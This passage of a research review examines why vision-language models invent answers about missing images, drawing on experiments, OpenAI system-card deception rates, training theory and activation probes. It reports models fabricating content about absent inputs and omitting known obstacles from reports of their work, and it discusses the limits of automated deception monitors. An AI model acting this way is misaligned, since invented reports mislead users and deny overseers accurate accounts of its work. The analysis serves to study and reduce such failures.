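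In the full experiment, the invention rates of all three models rose sharply between the first and second levels. Much of that rise may come from a change in the task rather than in tone. At the first level, the model is asked whether the detail is visible, and "no" is a complete and correct answer. At the other levels, it is asked for the detail itself.

Above the second level, more pressure didn't always lead to more invention. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell between levels two and three, Qwen2-VL-7B's between three and four, and MiniCPM-V 2.6's at level five. Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile language triggers the models' safety training and makes them refuse. The prompts are a poor test of that idea because even the fifth, which orders the model to answer immediately "without refusal, explanation, or deviation", contains no insult or threat. Two of the three drops also came at levels no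 more hostile than a firm instruction.

The fifth level has other problems. As printed, its prompt for clocks asks for the "name" on the clock instead of the time. If the models received that wording, their replies in the clock categories aren't comparable with those at lower levels. Also at this level, a model asked for the name on an unreadable badge replied that it should not disclose the name for privacy and security reasons. The scoring rules count a refusal as avoiding invention, but this one implies that the name was legible.

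The same group, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), enlarged the experiment to 800 pictures and nine open models in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They added scenes from which an expected object is absent. Several models almost never claimed that the absent object was there, however forceful the request, yet the same models readily invented text and times. This is probably because "the object isn't there" is a natural answer, while a request to read a clock has no equally natural negative answer.

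At the highest level of pressure, most models invented a time for nearly every unreadable clock, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forceful language triggers refusals. In the larger study, an automated check found that only 717 of the 800 pictures strictly met the design, so the detail may have been readable in some of the others.

### Presupposition and format

Wordings that encourage invention tend to presuppose an image showing what the question asks about, prescribe a form of answer that leaves no room to say there is no such image, or both. The benchmark prompts used by Asadi and colleagues do both. The MicroVQA prompt refers to "the microscopy image" and requires the model to answer, stating that it "MUST select exactly one answer".

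A false presupposition and a restricted answer format each seem to matter separately. The line about an attachment raised mirage rates without limiting the reply, so a false presupposition can be enough. Format must explain most of the difference between the two instructions that Ahmed and colleagues tested, because both refer to visual input but only the one requiring a bare answer raised the rate. OpenAI has also run a test with strict output formats.

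Format is the easier problem to fix, because a prompt can offer "no image was provided" as an answer, as *SalArt-VQA* did, though not every model uses that option reliably. Presuppositions are much harder to avoid because they are part of how people normally ask about pictures. Gemini-3-Pro invented a Texas plate when asked "What is the license plate number shown?" The question sounds neutral, but it presupposes that there is a picture, that it contains a license plate and that the number is legible.

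## Developers' tests and reports from products in use

OpenAI has tested several of its models on questions with the images removed, and it publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's training and safety tests. Outside researchers can run the same kind of test, but only a developer knows how it trained the model and can compare the results with a large sample of real conversations.

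### Questions about missing charts

OpenAI's test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removes all the charts, sends the questions alone and measures the share that the model answers anyway.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the rate at 87% for o3, the company's previous reasoning model (often quoted as 86.7%), and 9% for GPT-5. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on two versions of the test, one with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and one with lenient requirements. The table adds three related measures from the same cards. All four models reason before they answer.

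| Rate of deception, as OpenAI counts it | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts removed, single version | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Charts removed, strict format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Charts removed, lenient format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle or no solution | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
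| Real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 followed a change in training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were requests with important content removed, such as a question about an unavailable image. The test closely resembles this training, so the 9% may overstate how well GPT-5 notices missing input in general. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that have no proper answer, GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, only nine points more than o3.

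GPT-5.1 answered 34% of the questions about missing charts in OpenAI's test, but its mirage rate was 81% on Phantom-0, an outside test by Asadi and colleagues. The tests differ in subject matter and scoring, and possibly in how much the model reasoned, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from OpenAI's training on similar tasks.

The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is also uncertain, because OpenAI changed the test between the two cards. In August it counted replies classified as deceptive, but in the December card it describes the measure as whether the model attempts an answer. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both results come from the same card.

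### Did the output format cause the rise?

OpenAI initially found that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. After a closer look, OpenAI attributed this partly to prompts with strict output requirements. When the required format conflicted with abstaining, GPT-5.2 followed the format.

The lenient version of the test shows how much this explains. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the two rates rose by:

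strict: 88.8 − 34.3 = 54.5 points

lenient: 54 − 34.1 = 19.9 points

If the rise under lenient prompts is what would have happened without the strict requirements, those requirements account for the other 34.6 points, or a little under two thirds of the total. OpenAI is therefore right that they partly explain the rise, but the card gives no explanation for the remaining third or more. It also gives no example of a lenient prompt, so some of those prompts may still have discouraged the model from mentioning the missing chart.

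A strict format doesn't necessarily increase invention. GPT-5.1's two rates are nearly identical, whereas the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B doubled when Ahmed and colleagues asked for direct answers. GPT-5.1 must often have broken the format to point out that there was no chart. Many users would prefer that, but it could cause an error in software that expects an integer.

Later evidence fits OpenAI's explanation reasonably well. In the *SalArt-VQA* control experiment, GPT-5.4 always reported the missing image when that was one of the listed answers. A model that prioritizes instructions should do well when the instructions include a way to abstain.

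### Whether an invented answer is deception

OpenAI classifies confident answers about missing images as deception, which it defines as a reply that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". It says models can learn this during training because a fallible grader may reward a confident answer even when the model's own reasoning shows uncertainty. Missing images, broken tools and impossible coding tasks all allow a model to claim it did something it couldn't have done. Rewarding the model for honestly admitting this is a remedy in all three cases.

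The definition fits if the reasoning includes a statement that there is no chart and the reply gives a number anyway, because the reply then misrepresents the reasoning. But if the reasoning describes an invented chart, like many of the traces that Asadi and colleagues collected, the reply matches it. OpenAI could still argue that "the chart shows 14" implies that the model examined a chart, which it never did. On that reading, every mirage is deceptive, even if nothing in the model represents the image as missing. The card is inconsistent on this point, since it also describes GPT-5.2 as more willing to "hallucinate" answers.

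The gap between the strict and lenient rates is some evidence of which case is more common. If the questions in the two versions are comparable, GPT-5.2 would have declined about 35% of them under a lenient format but answered them under a strict one. Some small models seem to need to write about a picture before they can detect that something is wrong with it, but GPT-5.2 reasons before it answers under either format, so it probably did detect the missing chart in these cases. Calling them "deception" is defensible, but the word is harsh because the instructions gave the model no permitted way to report the problem.

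The rates alone can't show whether the model detected that the chart was missing in the 54% of cases it answered even under the lenient format. The choice of remedy depends on this, because a model that detects a missing image needs an acceptable way to report it, while one that doesn't may need software that checks for the image first.

### Monitoring real conversations

OpenAI also estimates how often its models deceive people in normal use. An automated monitor checks the reasoning behind a large sample of replies and flags deceptive ones. It flagged 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's, a drop of about four fifths, but the same update made answers about missing charts more common.

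The two results are compatible because the 1.6% covers many behaviors, including lying about what a tool returned, fabricating facts or citations, and claiming to do work in the background. OpenAI gives no separate rate for missing images, which are presumably rare in real conversations. If one reply in 1,000 concerned a missing image, a rise in the mirage rate from 34.3% to 88.8% would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the total, too little to notice next to a fall of six points.

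The monitor may also be worse at catching mirages than other kinds of deception. On an internal set of labeled conversations, OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones and that 81% of its flags were correct, but those figures combine many types of deception. When the reasoning and the reply describe the same invented chart, they don't conflict, so the monitor would have to check whether the conversation contained an image.

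### Tests on later models

OpenAI has used other deception tests for several later models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describe how OpenAI estimated deception before release. It took anonymized conversations with the previous model, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and labeled the results automatically. The estimates for GPT-5.5 suggested an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that its anonymization process caused false positives. The vision tests in both cards measure how models respond to harmful requests that include images, so they don't show whether a model notices that an image is missing.

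OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of health conversations, and was worse at seeking context when information might be missing. The benchmark did not involve images, but a model that rarely asks for missing details may also be less likely to ask for a missing scan.

The deception section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called Broken Search Tool, in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. A reply counts as a failure if it doesn't acknowledge that the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

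This improvement may not carry over to missing images. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate with a broken browsing tool hardly changed, while the rate on missing charts rose sharply. In that older browsing test, the model received an error message every time it called the tool, but a missing image usually produces no such message. The newer search test may be more like a missing image if the tool is absent.

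The experiment by Han and colleagues also suggests a smaller improvement. GPT-5.6-Sol withheld an answer because of the missing image in 15% of replies, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 48%. The share of replies that failed to do this therefore fell from 85% to 52%, far less than a tenfold reduction. Han and colleagues' results are more useful for comparing developers than any company's own tests, because they sent the same questions to models from several companies.

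OpenAI ran its deception tests without the instructions it adds to its own products to prevent this kind of behavior. Asadi and colleagues suspected that the chat apps had guardrails, which may have been similar instructions in earlier products.

OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include a newer test called Blocker Deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

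When an agent fails to find a file, its context contains a record of the failure. Omitting that failure from the final report fits OpenAI's definition of deception better than answering a question about an image that never arrived. A model could improve on one of these problems and get worse on the other.

### "Restored" photographs

In June 2026, a related failure in products that generate images attracted attention after Kris Kashtanova posted on X that ChatGPT produced strange pictures when someone asked it to restore a photograph without attaching one. Other users replied with their own results, many of them disturbing.

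Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, tried the prompt on two products:

| Input | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No attachment | Pointed out that no image was attached | Generated unrelated pictures |
| Blank white image | Generated strange scenes | Returned the same white image |

ChatGPT kept saying that the attachment was missing, even when Gangwar insisted that there was one. Each product handled either the missing image or the blank one correctly and failed on the other, which is another reason to test the two separately.

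The prompt made this result likely because it referred to a photo that was not attached and asked for only the restored image, with no questions or explanation. It also apologized for the photo's strange content, which probably explains why so many of the pictures were unsettling.

These anecdotes can't provide a failure rate, because people are more likely to post a disturbing picture than a reply asking for the missing attachment, and Gangwar describes only a handful of attempts. When Gangwar questioned ChatGPT, it replied that the scene was a hallucination and that it should have said there was nothing to restore. That reply is accurate, but ChatGPT wrote it after Gangwar had raised the problem, so it doesn't show that the model detected the blank image beforehand.

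### How a failed upload becomes a report

People rarely ask about a missing photograph on purpose, and the cause is more likely to be a fault in the software between the user and the model. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists several such faults. An upload can fail, a scanned PDF may contain no machine-readable text, the software may cut off a long file, or a link may lead to a login page. According to the essay, the software often doesn't pass the error on to the model, so the model fills the gap using the prompt, the file name and its general knowledge. The essay is a useful description of what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often these faults occur.

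For an image, the failure could unfold like this:

1. A user selects a scan and types a question. The app displays a thumbnail from the user's own device, so the upload seems to have worked.
2. The server fails to retrieve the file. Instead of stopping, it sends the model the question alone, perhaps with a line stating that there is one attachment.
3. The model receives no visual tokens and writes a plausible report.
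4. The app shows the report to the user, or another program extracts a value from it and stores that value in a database.

The program that reads the model's reply can hide the error completely. If the program expects a whole number and the model replies that there is no image, the program can't read the reply and will probably raise an error, which alerts somebody to the fault. But if the model invents a number, the program accepts it. For such automated systems, GPT-5.2's rate of 88.8% under strict output requirements is more relevant than its 54% under lenient ones.

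A hypothetical example shows how often this might happen. Suppose 1 upload in 1,000 fails without an error message, and the model gives a mirage in 60% of those cases:

1/1,000 × 60% = 6 reports in 10,000

Those six reports describe images that the model never received. Both inputs are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each. With the same failure rate, GPT-5's 9% would give about 1 such report in 10,000, and GPT-5.2's 88.8% would give about 9.

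The average can also mislead, because software faults tend to cluster. At 6 in 10,000, a service that handles 50,000 images a day would average 30 such reports a day. But if a bug dropped every image for an hour, about 2,080 requests would reach the model without one. At a mirage rate of 60%, the model would invent about 1,250 reports in that hour, and spot checks on other days would not detect the problem.

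Hetzscholdt's essay lists harms from invented content, but none of them involve missing images. They include more than 2,000 court cases involving AI hallucinations and Deloitte's partial refund on an A$440,000 government contract. Harm from a missing image would be harder to trace. If nobody kept a copy of the request that the model received, an investigator who later found a wrong report would probably assume that the scan had simply been misread.

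## Why standard training permits invented answers

Software faults can cause a request to reach a model without its image, but they don't explain why the model answers instead of asking for the file. Ahmed and colleagues trace this to the standard training objective. They prove that it barely penalizes a model for ignoring images when the question gives away most of the answer, and that it puts no constraint on answers about missing or wrong images. Their explanation of how models then behave relies on an unproven assumption.

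### What the training loss measures

A training example for a vision-language model consists of an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on the example depends on the probability it gave to the correct one:

loss = −log₂ p(A | Q, V)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 1 loses nothing, while a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/10 costs 3.32 bits. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss. (Ahmed and colleagues use natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the argument.)

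Some loss is unavoidable when the available information doesn't settle the answer. Entropy is the lowest average loss that a predictor with that information can reach. H(A|Q) is the entropy of the answer for a predictor that knows only the question, and H(A|Q,V) is the entropy for one that also has the image. The difference is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds once the question is known:

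I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

### The cost of ignoring the image

First, the best model that ignores the image has an average loss exactly I(A;V|Q) higher than that of the best model that uses it. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any situation in which a predictor has certain information. Let p(a) be the true frequency of each answer in that situation and r(a) the probability that the predictor assigns to it. The average loss splits into two parts: −Σ p(a) log r(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a)/r(a)].
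2. The first part is the entropy, which the predictor can't change. The second part is never negative. This follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which gives Σ p(a) ln [r(a)/p(a)] ≤ Σ r(a) − Σ p(a) = 0. It is zero only when r equals p, so the best strategy is to report the true frequencies.
3. For a model that uses the image, the information is the question and the image, and its lowest possible loss is H(A|Q,V). A model that ignores the image has to give the same probabilities whatever the picture shows, so its lowest possible loss is H(A|Q).
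4. Subtracting one from the other gives I(A;V|Q).

Suppose that the answer to a certain yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time, and that the image settles every case. A perfect reader of images has a loss of zero. The best model that ignores them always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is:

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

| Share of "yes" answers | Average loss from ignoring the image |
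|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 bits |
| 90% | 0.469 bits |
| 99% | 0.081 bits |

When 99% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that never uses the image has an average loss of about 0.081 bits per question, very close to the optimum of zero. Using the image would still lower the loss, but the penalty for ignoring it is concentrated in a few examples. Over 100 such questions, the model that ignores images has a total loss of about 8.1 bits, 6.6 of them from the single "no".

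The theorem concerns the lowest loss that a model flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities could reach over the whole distribution of training data. It therefore doesn't show that training produces models that ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the result "does not show that the optimiser selects one".

The paper supports that step with an argument about learning speed. The language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it can predict many answers before it learns to use the image. Training corrects the model on each example in proportion to how far the probability of the right answer falls short of 1. If the model already gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the nine in ten examples where "yes" is right each produce a correction only a tenth of the maximum, which leaves little pressure to learn from the image. This argument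 is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### How much do images add in practice?

Ahmed and colleagues looked for a rough indication of I(A;V|Q), which can't be read directly from a benchmark score. They gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. The table shows averages over the five models for six of the benchmarks. The replies missing from the middle columns were empty, and most of them came from GPT-5.5.

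| Benchmark | Answered without the image | Declined without the image | Accuracy gained from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 86% | 0% | 3 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 80% | 3% | 1 point |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 75% | 13% | 13 points |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 61% | 23% | 54 points |
| DocVQA (documents) | 39% | 43% | 77 points |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 33% | 49% | 75 points |

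Models answered without the image most often on benchmarks where the image added least, as expected if they learned to rely on the question wherever it was enough. The correlation across all ten benchmarks is −0.87. But it is near zero within each question format (−0.07 for multiple choice and −0.05 for open-ended questions), so the pattern may only mean that models rarely decline when they have options to choose from. The result also doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem is about training data and these are test questions.

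The DocVQA row shows a more important limit of the first result. Providing the image raises scores by 77 points there, so these models clearly use it, yet they still answered 39% of the questions without it. The first result can't explain why models that use images also invent answers when the images are missing.

### Answers that training never checks

The training loss is an average over the training examples, and in standard data every example pairs a question with the image it is about. Two models that give the same outputs on these examples have the same loss, even if they respond very differently to a black frame or another patient's scan. A model will still respond to such inputs, even though its responses to them were never part of the loss.

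This much is proved, given the premise about the data. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q), summed over images v

Here p̂(v|q) is the probability the model assigns to each image v, given the question q. The formula doesn't require the model to form anything like a picture. If p̂ matches how often each image accompanies the question in the training data, the sum is p(a|q), the frequency of each answer given the question alone. When the image is missing, a model that reads images perfectly would then respond exactly like the best model that ignores them.

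The supposition would explain why invented diagnoses can lean towards serious disease, since people tend to collect images that show something notable. For example, of the training pictures paired with requests to diagnose a mole, 50% might show melanoma, 20% other cancers and 30% harmless moles. A model that averages over them would diagnose cancer in 70% of its replies about missing pictures, although most moles are harmless. If it were set to always pick the most probable answer, it would diagnose melanoma every time.

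Ahmed and colleagues approximate the average by the single most likely image, which is accurate only if one kind of image dominates. When asked repeatedly about the same missing image, Gemini-3-Pro gave many different diagnoses, which fits an average better than a single most likely image.

The account is also consistent with the opposite skew, found in three models that mostly denied findings on missing chest X-rays. Radiology reports mention many findings only to rule them out, so most training images matching a question about a particular finding may well be negative. But an explanation that fits either result is hard to test without knowing the training data. A researcher could train the same model separately on two datasets that differ only in their share of diseased images, and check whether the invented findings shift with that share.

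Ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't include invalid images. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on valid images only, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. However, OpenAI included tasks with missing images in GPT-5's training.

### The shortest route to the answer

Asadi and colleagues had earlier proposed a less formal version of the first result. A person asked about an image would look at it, because a person hasn't memorized a large part of the internet. A model that has may find it easier to predict the answer from the question alone, and it may learn to do so because training rewards only the correct next word. They call this a hypothesis and suggest testing it with controlled changes to training.

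*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each question and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with diagrams, varying what accompanied each problem, and then tested every version with the real diagrams.

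| Diagram during training | Gain in accuracy over the untrained 17.5% | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 points | 100% |
| Written description of it | 17.1 points | 72% |
| None | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Plain gray canvas | 12.5 points | 52% |

More than half of the improvement required no diagrams. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with gray canvases produced 78% of the full gain. Learning to format answers properly can't be the main reason, because the shares of the gain were similar on problems where the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

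The experiment supports the idea that a model can earn its reward without using the diagrams, but the models trained without diagrams didn't learn to ignore them. When the researchers removed the diagrams from the test, no trained version scored even five points higher than the untrained model. What the models learned from the problem text helped mainly when they also had a real diagram.

Ye and colleagues then built a task that a model can't solve from the question alone. Each picture shows labeled points on a grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Many pictures come in pairs with the same question but different answers. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 0.3% of the time without the pictures. Training on the pictures raised its accuracy on a denser set from 42.5% to 87.5%, while training on gray canvases produced almost no gain.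 Adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds.

We would expect this pattern from the loss gap, although these models learned from rewards rather than the loss in the theorem. Making the picture necessary teaches a model to use it, but not necessarily to report that it is missing. When tested with gray canvases, the trained model had zero accuracy, which could mean either that it declined to answer or that it made up a coordinate.

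### Visual expectations learned from text

The shortest-route hypothesis assumes that language models learn a good deal about how things look before they receive any images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this knowledge in more than 100 experiments. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, attached an image encoder to each, gave them all the same training with images, and compared their scores on visual tasks.

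Text that describes the visual world helped, but the benefit leveled off quickly. Text about code, mathematics and science kept improving the scores until it made up about three quarters of the mixture. The researchers conclude that models learn two kinds of visual prior from text, one for perception and one for reasoning. The evidence that these are clearly separate is modest, resting on correlations of 0.37 and 0.33 between types of task, but the experiments give strong evidence that text alone prepares a model for visual questions.

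They also tried adding a stage of "blind" tuning before ordinary tuning with images. In the blind stage, they trained a model on questions and answers about images without giving it the images. The table shows average scores for the better of their two large models.

| Type of task | Ordinary tuning | With blind tuning first |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| General | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Spatial and counting tasks | 46.6 | 47.3 |
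| Text and charts | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| All | 38.6 | 39.6 |

The overall score rose, but the model got worse at reading text and charts, where guessing helps least. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have adopted the change. Han, Tong and colleagues advise against making the change standard practice, because it trains a model to answer when it should report that the image is missing.

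They also sent two multiple-choice questions without images to various models. One asked which of four things was visible: a purple and white striped wall, a person's arm, a purple triangle or a building. Of the 17 replies they list, 15 gave an answer and two pointed out that there was no image. Eight chose the arm. Qwen-Max answered "Red and white striped wall", which wasn't one of the options.

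This is a small, informal test, and the question asked for a single phrase, which discourages models from declining to answer. But two of the models that answered, QwQ-32B and Kimi K2, accept only text. Training on images and text together, which Asadi and colleagues say produces mirages, can't be the whole explanation if models without any visual training produce them too. A text-only model has learned from many questions followed by answers, and a question about a missing picture looks much like any other question.

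### Rewards for answering

Another explanation focuses more on post-training, in which developers turn a general language model into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On a five-option question about a missing image, a random guess earns 0.2 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining.

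Both explanations could be true. In the account by Ahmed and colleagues, training says nothing about declining, whereas here it actively discourages it.

The best evidence that training actively discourages models from admitting they don't know comes from text problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on math problems, rewarding correct answers. They then tested the models on problems made unanswerable by a missing fact or some other flaw. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, but the trained models did so on at most 8% of the unanswerable math problems. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention on those, three of the models abstained on 73% to 90% of the unanswerable problems in their own test set, but the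 smallest did so on only 1%.

Other kinds of post-training have different effects. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested successive versions of one model. Training on example answers and human preferences tended to increase appropriate abstention, while the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it. Post-training as a whole did little to improve abstention on questions that lacked necessary context, the closest text equivalent of a missing image. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models abstain too often on answerable questions when "Unknown" was among the options.

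A penalty for wrong answers seems an obvious remedy, but it has to be the right size. If a wrong answer costs λ points and a model is right with probability p, answering beats abstaining when:

p − λ × (1 − p) > 0, or λ < p / (1 − p)

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on a small language model that solved about 70% of its math problems, which puts the threshold at 2.34. With smaller penalties, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where abstaining would have scored better. With a penalty four times the threshold, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. It seems to have learned a general habit of answering or abstaining more than it learned to judge each problem.

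Such a habit would be a particular problem for missing images because they are rare. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with an image and 30% without, and 1% of images are missing. When the image is missing, abstaining is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. But the model's overall accuracy is 79.5%, so a general habit of answering scores better than abstaining until the penalty reaches 0.795/0.205 = 3.9. With a penalty of 1, a model that can't tell the two cases apart would keep answering everything.

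Evidence from vision-language models is thinner and less clear. *HumblePRM* (2026) compared two kinds of reward on 931 questions with ambiguous images. Before training, the model declined to answer and cited the unclear image in 48.7% of cases. Rewarding only the final answer left this rate at 48.3%, while rewarding individual reasoning steps raised it to 61.6%. The final-answer reward didn't teach this model to abstain, but unlike in the math experiments, it didn't destroy the existing tendency to do so.

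Mirages don't require rewards for answering, since they also occur in models that never received such rewards. BLIP2-OPT-2.7B produced a mirage on almost every invalid input in the tests by Miah and colleagues, although it combines an image encoder with a language model that had not been tuned on instructions or human preferences.

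## Evidence from models' internal activations

When a model answers a question about a missing image, it may or may not have detected that the image is missing. Its reply can't show which, and explanations based on training don't either, so some researchers have examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing the reply.

At each layer of a language model, every token has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called its activation. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

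z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability of a mirage = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The h values are the activation. Training sets the probe's weights w and constant b, and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. For example, a probe might recover the length of a question even if length has no effect on the answer.

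### Labeling the replies

*Mirage Probes* compares a model's replies to each question with and without the image. It labels the with-image reply "mirage-like" if both replies give the same answer in similar words (cosine similarity of word counts above 0.7). The label is "non-mirage-like" if the no-image reply expresses uncertainty about the missing image or says that the question can't be answered without it. The paper discards unclear cases.

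GPT-4o mini then paraphrases each question four times. If the five versions produce at least one reply of each kind, the researchers take one of each as a matched pair. Because the two replies concern the same image and nearly the same question, a probe can't succeed just by learning which topics produce mirages.

The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. The researchers probed every layer at four sites: the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), the output of the attention step, each attention head, and the feed-forward network. They took the activations while the model reprocessed the whole conversation, including its finished reply, so the results can't show what the model had detected before it began to answer.

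The labels may also be wrong. A model might say that a missing X-ray shows no collapsed lung, then receive the X-ray, examine it properly and give the same answer in similar words. The answer would be labelled "mirage-like" even though the image confirmed it. The reverse error is also possible, because a model that declines to answer without an image may still ignore the image when it has one. A better test would be to swap in an image with a different correct answer, as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

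Even in a matched pair, the only certain difference is how the model behaved without the image. The paraphrases may also differ in other ways, such as how prominently they mention the image.

### What the probes recovered

The table gives accuracies for probes trained on residual-stream activations from matched pairs. Chance is 50%. The text classifier's only input is which words and word pairs appear in the with-image reply.

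| Model and benchmark | Paired replies | Text classifier | Plain probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 98 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 18 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 222 | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 202 | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

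The plain probe leads the text classifier by 1 to 13 points. The researchers write that it leads for every model, benchmark and site, but in their appendix, a probe on Ovis's feed-forward outputs scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the text classifier's 66.7%. That comparison used only nine pairs. On larger sets without matched pairs, the text classifier beat the plain residual-stream probe in all six comparisons. The text classifier also never receives the questions, so comparing the probe with it can't rule out that the probe responds to how the questions were worded.

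The difference probe does much better, but its task is partly circular. Its input is the activation with the image minus the activation without it, so it needs two runs of the model. The no-image run supplies half of that input, and the non-mirage label comes from phrases in the no-image reply. The method's description does not specify which reply the model takes as input in the no-image run. If it is the no-image reply, the activation encodes the words that determined the label, and even if it is the with-image reply, the activation could reflect how likely the model was to decline. A text classifier given the no-image reply would probably score close to 100%, so the probe's 97.4% is weak evidence of a hidden mirage signal.

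Another problem with the attention-head results is that the researchers report the accuracy of whichever head did best on the test data. If 1,000 independent probes guessed at random on a 100-item test, the best would typically score about 66%. The researchers averaged over several data splits, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. This makes Qwen's 63.7% on MMMU-Pro hard to interpret.

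### Text alone or a false internal picture?

The plain probes do best on VQA-RAD. The researchers propose that this is because there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, "textual bias", the model answers from the wording and ignores the image. In the second, a "spurious image", the wording evokes a false internal picture that the model treats as real. If VQA-RAD produced mostly the second kind and the other benchmarks produced a mixture, a single probe would work best on VQA-RAD.

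GPT-5 mini judged that a person would need the image to answer the question in 98% of the mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD, 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. For MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, separate probes were trained on the questions judged to need the image and on those judged not to. The probes performed about equally on both types, at 58% to 61%. If the two types produced different kinds of mirage, each probe should have done better on the type it was trained on.

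The researchers respond that a model may not need the image for the same questions as a person. They introduce the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) to measure how much the wording alone helps the model:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

If the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 30%, the PHI is ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. A negative value means the question makes the correct answer less likely. For Ovis, the average PHI is 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD.

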